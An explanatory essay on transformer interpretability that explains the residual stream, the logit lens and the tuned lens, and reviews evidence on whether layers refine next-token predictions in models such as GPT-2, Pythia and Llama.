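# What the logit lens and residual-stream analyses show about how transformers form predictions

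## What is the residual stream, and what can be claimed about its change from layer to layer?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are the units of the model's vocabulary, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and a vocabulary often has between 50,000 and 250,000 of them. The model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token in the text. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector after a given layer is the hidden state, and the sequence of hidden states at one token position is the residual stream.

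A transformer only needs its last hidden state to yield a prediction, but since 2020 researchers have also decoded the earlier ones. The simplest tool for this, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to intermediate hidden states, which gives a next-token prediction for every layer. Some researchers report only that these predictions change in an orderly way with depth. Others infer that the layers improve a prediction step by step, and a few describe a forward pass (one run of the input through all the layers) as a dynamical system with orbits and attractors. These accounts are appealing partly because of the architecture itself, before any experiment.

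### From a token to a prediction

Suppose the input is "The capital of France is". For the last token, "is", the model starts by looking up a vector in the embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Early transformers added a second vector to encode the token's position in the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that current models typically add position information later, inside the attention step. In such a model, the starting vector h(0) for "is" is the same in every sentence.

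Each layer has two blocks. Only the attention block moves information from one position to another, and it consists of several heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector from the hidden state at "is" and a key vector from the hidden state at every position up to and including "is". It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the positions' value vectors, which are also linear functions of their hidden states. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the hidden state at "is". A head can therefore bring information about "France" to the position where the model has to predict "Paris".

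The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons, typically four times as many as the hidden state has coordinates), multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size, and adds the result. With both blocks of layer l written as one function F_l, the update is

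h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

The formula simplifies what each layer does. The MLP receives the hidden state after attention has added to it, and the attention part of F_l also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions. The same h(l) at "is" can therefore lead to a different h(l+1) if the preceding text differs.

After all L layers have applied their updates, the last hidden state is the sum h(L) = h(0) + F_0(h(0)) + … + F_{L−1}(h(L−1)). The model normalises h(L) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results to give the predicted distribution.

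The sum holds only because of where the model applies normalisation. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The original transformer of 2017 normalised the stream itself after every addition, which is now called post-LN. In the pre-LN arrangement, each block normalises only the copy of the stream that it takes in, so the stream itself is not normalised between blocks. One more normalisation follows the final layer, according to *A Survey of Transformers* (2021). The change to pre-LN was meant to make training easier. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that post-LN models have large gradients near the output at the start of training, which makes a slow warm-up of the learning rate necessary, and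 that pre-LN models can do without it.

Pre-LN also makes the stream easier to interpret, because nothing rescales the running total between layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, designed their method mainly for pre-LN models and left a post-LN model, OPT 350M, out of their results. However, the final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole of h(L), so one layer's contribution to a logit depends on what all the others have added.

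Some recent models also replace the single stream with several parallel streams and learned mixing between them. *mHC* (2025) adapts this design, called hyper-connections, for large-scale training, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four streams. In the notation of *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), the hidden state of such a model is a matrix with one row per stream. Before each layer function, learned weights combine the rows into the single vector that the function takes as input. The update above would need restating for these models, but GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, which are used throughout the research on intermediate predictions, have a single stream.

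### Reading from and writing to a shared stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) interprets the sum as a communication channel, a view that much later work assumes. A component reads from the residual stream by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. The stream itself computes nothing. Apart from normalisation, reading and writing are both linear, so we can multiply the output matrix of an earlier component by the input matrix of a later one. The product measures how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them.

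The algebra is sound, but Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. *Talking Heads* later reported that two complete language models write features into low-rank subspaces of the stream (spaces spanned by a few directions), which subsequent layers read.

The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of output it must carry. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until another component removes it. They saw hints of removal in some neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so that the neurons subtract what they have just read.

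A layer can add a vector that cancels what an earlier layer wrote, or one that makes the prediction worse, and the additive formula still holds. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore wrong to state that the additive structure "ensures that information is preserved and incrementally refined across depth". Whether trained layers refine anything has to be measured.

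A hidden state also contains much besides a prediction of the next token. Attention heads at later positions use it, so the stream at "France" has to carry information for the prediction at "is" as well as for its own. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding mostly interact with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to each other. Decoding through the unembedding therefore shows only part of what the state contains. The part of the stream that runs straight from embedding to unembedding, without passing through any layer, can affect only how likely one token is to directly follow another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

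In trained transformers, some coordinates of the hidden state behave differently from random directions, although the architecture gives individual coordinates almost no special role. If the residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model computes the same function with different numbers in every coordinate. (LayerNorm breaks this symmetry slightly because it treats coordinates one by one.) Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates per hidden state. In a typical layer, they found 20 to 60 coordinates that took extreme values. The extremes disappeared when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

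They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the special axes to training with Adam, a common algorithm that scales the step for each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam could have this effect. If the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, plain gradient descent produces the same model it would have produced without the rotation, but Adam doesn't. Findings about individual coordinates need to be checked on rotated vectors, but lengths, angles and decoded predictions don't, because they stay the same when the vectors and the weights that act on them are rotated together.

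### Measuring a prediction

A logit is a token's score before the softmax. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution p is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The KL divergence of p from q, Σ p log(p/q), measures how much lower a token's log-probability is under q than under p, averaged over tokens drawn from p. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and it generally changes if they are swapped. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. A model that always split its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

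For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. The entropy of this distribution, using base-2 logarithms, is 1.2 bits.

The claims a paper can support depend on which measure it uses. Entropy measures how confident a prediction is, and the KL divergence measures how far an intermediate prediction is from the model's final one. Neither depends on whether the prediction is correct. Perplexity is the only one of the three that compares the prediction with the text. On a token where the model's final prediction is wrong, the KL divergence can fall to zero over successive layers while the probability of the true token also falls.

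### Change across layers and change across tokens

Researchers use "dynamics" for two different processes, which *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls vertical and horizontal trajectories. A vertical trajectory is the sequence of one token's hidden states through the layers of a single forward pass. A horizontal trajectory is the sequence of the newest token's hidden states at one layer as the model generates text. A 32-layer model that generates 500 tokens produces 500 vertical trajectories of 32 steps each, and one horizontal trajectory per layer, each spanning all 500 tokens.

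A transformer runs the same network repeatedly along the horizontal axis, with each new token fed back in as input. Along the vertical axis, it has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, which is why Jaca and colleagues call the vertical map non-autonomous. Evidence about one process does not carry over to the other. For example, their study of how nearby trajectories diverge follows the horizontal axis, so it does not show whether the layers of one forward pass settle on a prediction. The logit lens and its successors work on the vertical axis.

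### Three claims about the layers

The weakest claim is the descriptive one, that decoded predictions or hidden states change regularly with depth. Belrose and colleagues claim that predictions read with the tuned lens, a logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer, tend to converge smoothly on the final output, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. Evidence against the descriptive claim would include erratic changes between layers, or a pattern that disappears with a different model or decoder. Belrose and colleagues also found some evidence of this kind in BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the plain logit lens often ranks the input token first in more than half the layers, ahead of any plausible continuation.

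According to the stronger refinement claim, successive layers improve a single running prediction. Falling perplexity does not establish this, because perplexity could fall even if no layer revised a guess. For example, early layers might work out that "France" is a country, middle layers might retrieve its capital, and the last layers might convert the result into a token. A decoder trained separately for each layer could still predict better at later layers, because each hidden state would contain more information to predict from.

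More direct evidence comes from comparing a layer's update with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found that the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time in every layer. The alignment was weak (cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude), but far stronger than expected by chance in a space with that many dimensions. Evidence against refinement would include layers whose updates do not reduce the loss, middle layers whose hidden states contain no next-token guess, or layers whose removal destroys one particular ability and leaves the rest intact.

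*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) treats refinement as compatible with the circuit hypothesis, which says that individual components do specialised jobs along distinct pathways. A model could well show both, but the more of the work specialised components do in a fixed order, the less "refinement" explains.

The dynamical-system claim is that concepts such as attractor, orbit or stability explain what the layers do. An attractor is a set of states to which a system returns after a disturbance, so the natural test is to disturb the hidden state and see whether it returns. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing hidden states with points from a two-dimensional grid. The path tended to recover towards its undisturbed course after a displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended far from it after a displacement at layer 0. The effect at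 layer 31 was even more drastic.

The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence either way, because hardly any layers remain for recovery. The failure at layer 0 counts more against the claim, because almost the whole network lies ahead. Recovery in the middle layers would not support the claim if untrained networks showed it too, or if it happened only because later layers add large vectors that swamp the displacement. Fernando and Guitchounts grant that transformers lack the inherent time-evolving dynamics of recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. Dynamical terms are therefore justified only if they help predict something about the layers that a plainer description would miss.

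## How does the logit lens work, and what did it show in GPT-2?

The descriptive claim goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), who decoded the hidden states of GPT-2's intermediate layers as if each were the last one. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Most of the resulting predictions made some sense, and they got closer to the model's final prediction in later layers. The author named the method the logit lens and had not seen it anywhere else. However, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, had tried nearly the same thing a few months earlier on BERT, a transformer that learns to restore masked words in a text instead of continuing it.

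### The formula and what it leaves out

In the notation of Belrose and colleagues, the logit lens is

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

Here h is the hidden state after any layer, LayerNorm is the model's own final normalisation, and W_U is its unembedding matrix. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The method needs no training, because the model already contains LayerNorm and W_U. W_U holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised hidden state. Tokens score highly when the normalised state points in roughly the same direction as their vectors.

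The model itself computes something longer. From layer l onward, its logits are

LayerNorm(h(l) + F_l(h(l)) + … + F_{L−1}(h(L−1))) W_U

and the lens sets every F term to zero. It therefore gives an exact answer to a hypothetical question: what would the model output if all later layers added nothing? In practice they always add something. To treat the answer as the model's prediction at layer l, a researcher also has to assume that a direction in the hidden state means the same thing at layer l as it does at the end.

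Normalisation makes readings from different layers harder to compare. LayerNorm brings a small early residual-stream vector up to the same scale as a large late one. The lens logits at successive layers are therefore not running totals of the final logits, and the confidence of an early reading depends partly on this rescaling.

Researchers still use the same formula. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides software for applying it to newer models such as Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. Wang says the method operates on the principle that intermediate states contain progressively refined predictions. The formula does not require this assumption, and anyone who makes it cannot also use the lens as evidence for it.

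### An example with three words

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, with the vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "the". Its hidden state starts at (1, 0). The first layer adds (0, 2), giving (1, 2), and the second adds (0, 1), giving (1, 3). The example leaves out normalisation, which would turn any two unequal numbers into 1 and −1 and hide most of the changes in the hidden state.

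| Hidden state | Logits for cat, dog, the | Top word and its probability | KL divergence of the final distribution from this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | cat, 0.67 | 1.3 bits |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3 | dog, 0.73 | 0.1 bits |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, −4 | dog, 0.88 | 0 bits |

The top word changes after the first layer, and the second layer only raises the new word's probability. The starting state is the vector for "cat". If the model uses the same vectors for its input and its output, it would start in this state whenever the last word it received was "cat". The lens would then be showing the input word rather than a first guess that the model later revised.

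GPT-2 uses the same token vectors at input and output, because its unembedding matrix is the transpose of its embedding matrix. As a result, when nostalgebraist decoded GPT-2's starting vectors, nearly all the probability went to the input token. The open question was what the lens would show between the input and the output.

### Readings from GPT-2

The post used the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which GPT-2 could not have memorised because it is older than the paper. The plots showed every other layer for two consecutive ten-token stretches from the middle of the abstract. The model also received the earlier text as input.

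One set of plots gave the top token at each layer. The early guesses were usually wrong, but many were sensible:

- After "We train GPT-3", an early guess was "000", as if the model's name were GPT-3000.
- After "GPT-3, an", early guesses included "enormous" and "massive".
- After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".
- After "model with 175", an early guess was "million". The final prediction was a comma, and the correct token was "billion".

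In the last example, the layers converged on a wrong answer, and the early guess was arguably closer to the truth. The plots measured agreement with GPT-2's own output, so they could not show whether later layers made predictions more accurate.

The top token reveals little about the other 50,256, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank, at every layer, of the token that GPT-2 finally ranked first. In most cases, that token was already near the top by the middle layers, even where the order of the leading candidates later changed.

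High ranks can partly reflect how common a token is. A decoder that always put commas and spaces near the top would often give the final token a good rank without using the context. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a small test from 2026, found signs of this in the smallest GPT-2 model. Across 60 prompts, the final token had a median rank of 43 at the earliest layer, but this worsened to 910 after the author subtracted a constant term that favours common tokens. The author is a self-described beginner who used AI to help write the code, so the exact numbers need checking. The 2020 plots may have avoided this term, because they used hidden states from before the learned part of the normalisation.

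The third set of plots showed the KL divergence of the final distribution from each layer's distribution. It fell sharply after the first layer and then declined fairly smoothly. From all three sets of plots, nostalgebraist described a general progression. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register, and better guesses followed, often long before the last layer. Some of these stages were missing in some cases. Nostalgebraist based this description on inspecting a few plots and did not count how often each stage occurred. Other researchers have since used many prompts to measure when the final answer appears.

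### The repeated word "plasma"

The prediction formed less gradually in another passage. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter, followed by the start of another, "Other times, when people say plasma", and looked at the prediction after the second "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because "when people say" appears word for word earlier in the text, so simply continuing the repetition would have given the right word.

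In another test, the same text repeated over and over. The lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network, even after several repeats.

These cases fit poorly with the idea of a guess that improves a little at every layer. For most of the network, the readings at "say" gave almost no sign of the right answer, and then it appeared. One possible reason is that an attention head fetched "plasma" from earlier in the text, so the hidden state at the second "say" did not have to store it before then. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, induction heads do this kind of copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, and they appear only in models with at least two attention layers. This would explain why the copying cannot happen in the first layer, but not why GPT-2 needed nearly all of its 48 layers.

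### Why intermediate states can be decoded at all

As nostalgebraist pointed out, each layer of GPT-2 could rotate the hidden state before doing anything else with it. The model could still compute the same output, but the lens would be useless. In the three-word example, suppose the first layer also turned its result by 90 degrees, from (1, 2) to (−2, 1), and the second layer turned it back before adding its own part. The final output would be the same, but the lens would show a tie between "dog" and "the" after the first layer.

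The post gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. First, each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer can easily leave the state mostly as it is but can't easily change the coordinates of everything at once. Second, weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which should favour many small changes in the same direction over one large change. For example, if a change of size 1 requires a weight of size 1 in a single layer, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each contribute 0.1, the penalty is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1.

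This is plausible, but the post includes no test of it, such as a comparison of models trained with and without weight decay. Results from BERT suggest that the architecture is only part of the explanation. Kao and colleagues applied BERT's output layer to each layer's hidden states and counted how many of the input tokens it recovered. On a set of film-review sentences, it recovered more than 80% of them from the intermediate layers of most models. Recovery was much lower in BERT-large than in BERT-base, especially in the early layers, although both have residual connections and LayerNorm.

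According to Belrose and colleagues, the plain logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on GPT-Neo, another family of models with residual connections. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the plain lens outperformed a newer method at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2. The newer method is meant to correct for changes of coordinates between layers.

### The apparent disappearance of the input

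In GPT-2, the input token disappeared from the top of the logit lens readings after the first layer and almost never came back. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual switch from mostly input tokens to mostly output tokens, because if layers change the state a little at a time, the early layers should still look like the input. nostalgebraist tentatively concluded that GPT-2 "thinks in predictive space", meaning that it immediately converts each input into a guess about the output and then refines that guess.

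BERT behaves differently, probably because of how it is trained. It learns to output the text it received with the masked words restored, so its output layer can recover most tokens by returning the input. GPT-2 has to turn each token into a prediction of the next one, while keeping enough information about the original token in its hidden states for later positions to use, as when it copies "plasma".

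The sudden change was still puzzling because it contradicted the explanation based on weight decay and small steps. In the post, nostalgebraist considered whether GPT-2 might preserve the token in another form. The hidden state for "plasma" might encode the kind of word that usually follows "plasma", from which later layers could work out the original. This did not convince nostalgebraist, because layers do not share weights and each would have to learn the translation separately. If the idea were right, the earliest readings should also look like guesses made without context, but just as often they were nonsense such as "Garland". A commenter suggested more simply that the jump occurs because the embedding reflects a single token, whereas the first layer can already draw on hundreds of words of context.

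Other commenters found a problem with the measurement. The jump was largest in the plots of the KL divergence of the final distribution from each layer's, which the author had read as distances along a path from input to output. The commenter Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance. A distance is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but KL divergence can violate both conditions. In the three-word example, the divergence of the last distribution from the first is 1.3 bits, but that of the first from the last is 1.8 bits. The steps from first to middle and from middle to last add up to only 1.0 bits, less than the 1.8 bits for the direct comparison.

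The size of the jump also has a mathematical cause. The starting reading puts nearly all its probability on the input token, which is usually the wrong prediction, and KL divergence heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the plots, the divergence for the input could be far above 30. If the first layer only spread the probability equally over all 50,257 tokens, the divergence would fall to at most the logarithm of 50,257, which is 15.6 in bits or 10.8 with natural logarithms. Much of the apparent jump toward the output could therefore happen without any information about the next token.

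In an addendum, nostalgebraist accepted the correction and instead measured how far each layer's distribution was from the input. There was still a fast jump after the first layer, but it was far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. How well a token survived depended on its context, since the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across layers. The token "plasma" survived strikingly well at its first appearance. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" did not survive well at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract.

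The input token disappears partly because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The starting vector of token a adds the dot product of the vectors for a and b to the logit of b. This product is the same in both directions, so by itself it cannot express that "Obama" follows "Barack" much more often than the reverse. The direct path from embedding to unembedding can affect only such pair statistics, so Elhage and colleagues do not expect an unembedding to reverse the embedding. In GPT-2 it nearly does, so the starting vector alone would push the model to repeat the token it has just received. That prediction is rarely right, so some layer has to counteract it, but the algebra does not explain why this happens so early.

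### Information outside the reading

nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method is only one way to extract information from the hidden states, and expected them to contain other information that logits over tokens would not make understandable. The multiplication by the unembedding is not necessarily where this information gets lost. GPT-2 produces 50,257 logits from 1,600 numbers, which is normally more than enough to recover the normalised state exactly. But most of the plots show only the top token or the rank of one token, and a feature that changes thousands of logits slightly may not affect either.

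One proposal in the comments for finding out where the input goes was to train a linear decoder to reconstruct the input token from the hidden states at each layer. If the decoder succeeded by using directions that barely affect the logits, GPT-2 would be storing the input where the lens doesn't show it, and not in its guesses about the next token. nostalgebraist liked the idea but doubted that the embedding would leave any of the 1,600 coordinates mostly unused, since it has to fit so many tokens into so few numbers. Elhage and colleagues later found that embeddings and unembeddings in large models concentrate in a small fraction of the available dimensions. This makes such storage more plausible, although they looked at general directions and not at single coordinates.

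## Why does the logit lens fail on some models, and what does a trained lens repair?

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2 but failed on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried to fix this by keeping the model's last layer in the calculation and setting only the updates from the other later layers to zero. This helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues tested the modified lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B with part of the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

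On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returns the input token. In BLOOM 560M, it gives that token a very high probability at many layers. Belrose and colleagues attributed this to the lens's decoder, rather than to the models hardly predicting anything until the late layers, and developed the tuned lens to replace it.

### Bias toward certain tokens

The logit lens can mislead even where its predictions look sensible. Suppose a model's final layer gives commas an average probability of 5% over a large body of text, while the lens at layer 10 gives them 0.2%. The lens then underestimates the probability of commas in general, not just in particular sentences. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the model's final distributions over all positions, did the same for the lens distributions at one layer, and computed the KL divergence of the final average from the lens average.

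In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so for tokens drawn from the model's average final prediction, the lens's average probability is typically 16 to 32 times too low. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues argue that, because the logit lens is biased, its readings can't be interpreted as a belief that the model updates as evidence comes in. A rational observer's probabilities should not move in a predictable direction, since an observer who expects to raise the probability of a comma later should raise it now. But someone who knew the lens's bias at layer 10 could predict the average direction of later changes, because some of the movement from layer to layer is just the bias shrinking.

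### Why early states decode badly

The logit lens leaves out the updates from later layers, and these may be far from zero on average. In the three-word example from the previous section, the state starts at (1, 0) and the layers add (0, 3) in total. If they added (0, 3) on every input, the lens would always leave out the same constant, and its early readings would favour "cat" too much over "dog". The final normalisation and unembedding would also receive vectors unlike the ones they handled in training.

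Another cause is that a few coordinates vary far more than the others in some layers only. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two such coordinates. They dominate the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Because of LayerNorm, one huge coordinate also shrinks all the rest. If the lens depends on whether such an outlier is present, its perplexity can be high even at layers whose states encode a good prediction.

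Belrose and colleagues then removed the two outliers and compared the covariance matrices again. Matrices from layers further apart were less similar, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it. We would expect this pattern from representational drift, in which the encoding of the same information changes with depth. The pattern does not prove drift, because adding new information in unused directions would also change the covariance, even if the old encoding stayed the same.

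Drift can produce sensible-looking readings as well as nonsense. In the three-word example, the states (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 3) decode to "cat", "dog" and "dog". Suppose the model stores the first state with its coordinates swapped, as (0, 1), and the first layer swaps them back while adding its own part. The model's output stays the same, but the lens now gives "dog" at every step, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.73 and 0.88. The readings no longer show the change from "cat" to "dog", only a steady rise in the probability of "dog".

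### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for these problems in two steps. It first replaces the omitted updates, which the logit lens treats as zero, with a learned constant vector b_l, giving LogitLens(h + b_l). If later layers always added (0, 3), setting b_l to (0, 3) would repair the readings completely.

A constant cannot undo a change of coordinates. The second step is therefore to multiply the hidden state by a learned matrix A_l, which converts the encoding at layer l into the one that the final layer uses. In the swapped example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) would turn (0, 1) back into (1, 0). Together, the two steps give

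TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_l, b_l) the translator for layer l. They reuse the model's own normalisation and unembedding, which limits the number of new parameters. For the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 coordinates and 50,257 tokens, A_l has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a separate unembedding for each layer would need about 80 million. When they trained new unembeddings instead, they needed considerably more steps and larger batches, and often got worse perplexity.

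The translators are trained to minimise the average KL divergence of the model's final distribution from the tuned lens distribution, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If they were trained on the tokens that actually come next, they could learn facts about language that the model itself had missed. Learning such facts does not reduce the loss when the target is the model's output. However, a translator can still perform some of the computation that later layers would have done.

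Every translator starts with A_l as the identity matrix, so training begins from the plain logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight A40 graphics processors.

### Accuracy and transfer

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. It had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on all of them, and its readings varied less between independently trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens failed, and its bias was far lower.

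The lower bias is less impressive than the lower perplexity because a decoder can remove bias without reading the hidden state. Suppose a model's final probabilities for two tokens are 90% and 10% in half of all contexts, and 10% and 90% in the other half. A decoder that always outputs 50% for each token has no bias, but it uses no information about the context, and its average KL divergence is 0.53 bits. The average final distribution minimises the training loss among all constant outputs, so training should move a translator toward it when the translator can extract nothing from the hidden state.

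A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with a modest penalty. The penalty is lower when the two layers' covariance matrices are more similar (Spearman correlation −0.78), which fits with gradual drift across layers. In Pythia 12B, translators trained on layers with the outlier coordinates did worse on layers without them than the other way round.

Translators trained on one model can also work on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and used them with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On text like LLaMA's training data, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference. Fine-tuning barely changed the parts of the encoding that the lens uses,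 at least in this pair of models.

### Linear shortcuts and recurrent models

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, tried a simpler correction. They ran thousands of Wikipedia sentences through GPT-2 and BERT, then used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicted a later layer's hidden state from an earlier one. Unlike the tuned lens, their map has no constant term, and it is fitted to the final hidden state instead of the final distribution. When an earlier state could lead to two quite different final states, the regression predicts their average, and decoding that average may not give the average of their predictions.

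The shortcut still improved the readings. In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, its top token matched the model's final choice 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, it was more than 20 percentage points more accurate than direct decoding. In the first ten layers of BERT, direct decoding was almost never right.

Yom Din and colleagues also judged by hand whether BERT's top five tokens at each layer fitted the context grammatically in 50 sentences. With the shortcut, 85.4% did, compared with 52.8% without it. In one sentence, BERT had to fill in when a man had shoulder surgery. Halfway through the network, direct decoding gave "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the shortcut gave "2009" and "2008". BERT's final answers were months, such as "september". A later variant, *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), passes the state through a bottleneck with 1% as many coordinates, or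 16 for this GPT-2.

The tuned lens also works on models without attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained it on three Mamba models and one RWKV model. These models carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next instead of attending to all earlier tokens, but they still update a residual stream layer by layer for each token. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

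Like GPT-2, Mamba uses the same token vectors for input and output, and the lenses returned the input token in its earliest layers. Paulo and colleagues found that this made Mamba's logit lens perplexity much higher than RWKV's in early layers, although the two were similar in later layers. High perplexity at an early layer can therefore reflect the choice of embedding matrix more than the amount of information in the state.

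### Either lens on newer models

Software errors can look like failures of the lens. At the last layer, the logit lens should reproduce the model's output exactly, so an implementation is easy to check. An earlier version of the code for *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applied the final normalisation twice. On the Qwen3-Base models, the lens's top token at the last layer matched the model's own in 0% to 34% of cases before the correction and in 98% to 100% after it.

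*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports an anomaly at the final layer of a Qwen model that might have a similar cause. On geography questions, a score based on the logit lens was 0.002 at that layer, and the tuned lens raised it to 0.576. In Gemma, the tuned lens improved the middle layers but not the last one. The paper's interpretation is that Gemma's final layer has a different structure. Since the logit lens should be exact at the final layer, a coding error is worth ruling out first.

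Whether training improves a lens also depends on what the lens is used for. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used both lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which to add a steering vector, which pushes the model toward a certain output. Using the logit lens led to the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five types of question, while using the tuned lens did so for only one. For analogies, the layer chosen with the tuned lens was three away from the best, and steering there had only 8% of the best layer's effect.

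*LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. The share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of language model and image encoder and fell in the other three. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens did not significantly change the results on 100 yes-or-no questions, but this was an exploratory test with a single training run.

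Lens readings can be useful even in layers where the lens predicts the next token poorly. According to *LLM Microscope* (2025), both lenses help predict whether three Llama models will answer correctly, starting from very early layers. Those layers could be encoding something about the question, such as its difficulty, so the result doesn't show that they already contain the answer.

A newer alternative derives the correction from the model's later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix J_l before the usual normalisation and unembedding. To get J_l, the researchers measure how a small change in the state at layer l would change the final hidden states at the same and later positions, and average this over 1,000 passages of text. If J_l is the identity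 matrix, the method is the same as the logit lens.

One comparison of the lenses used Claude models from Anthropic and prompts that require an intermediate concept that is not part of the answer. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than either the Jacobian lens or the logit lens, because it tended to predict the final output instead. It recovered almost none when the next token was just a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was worse at this than the logit lens through most of the network.

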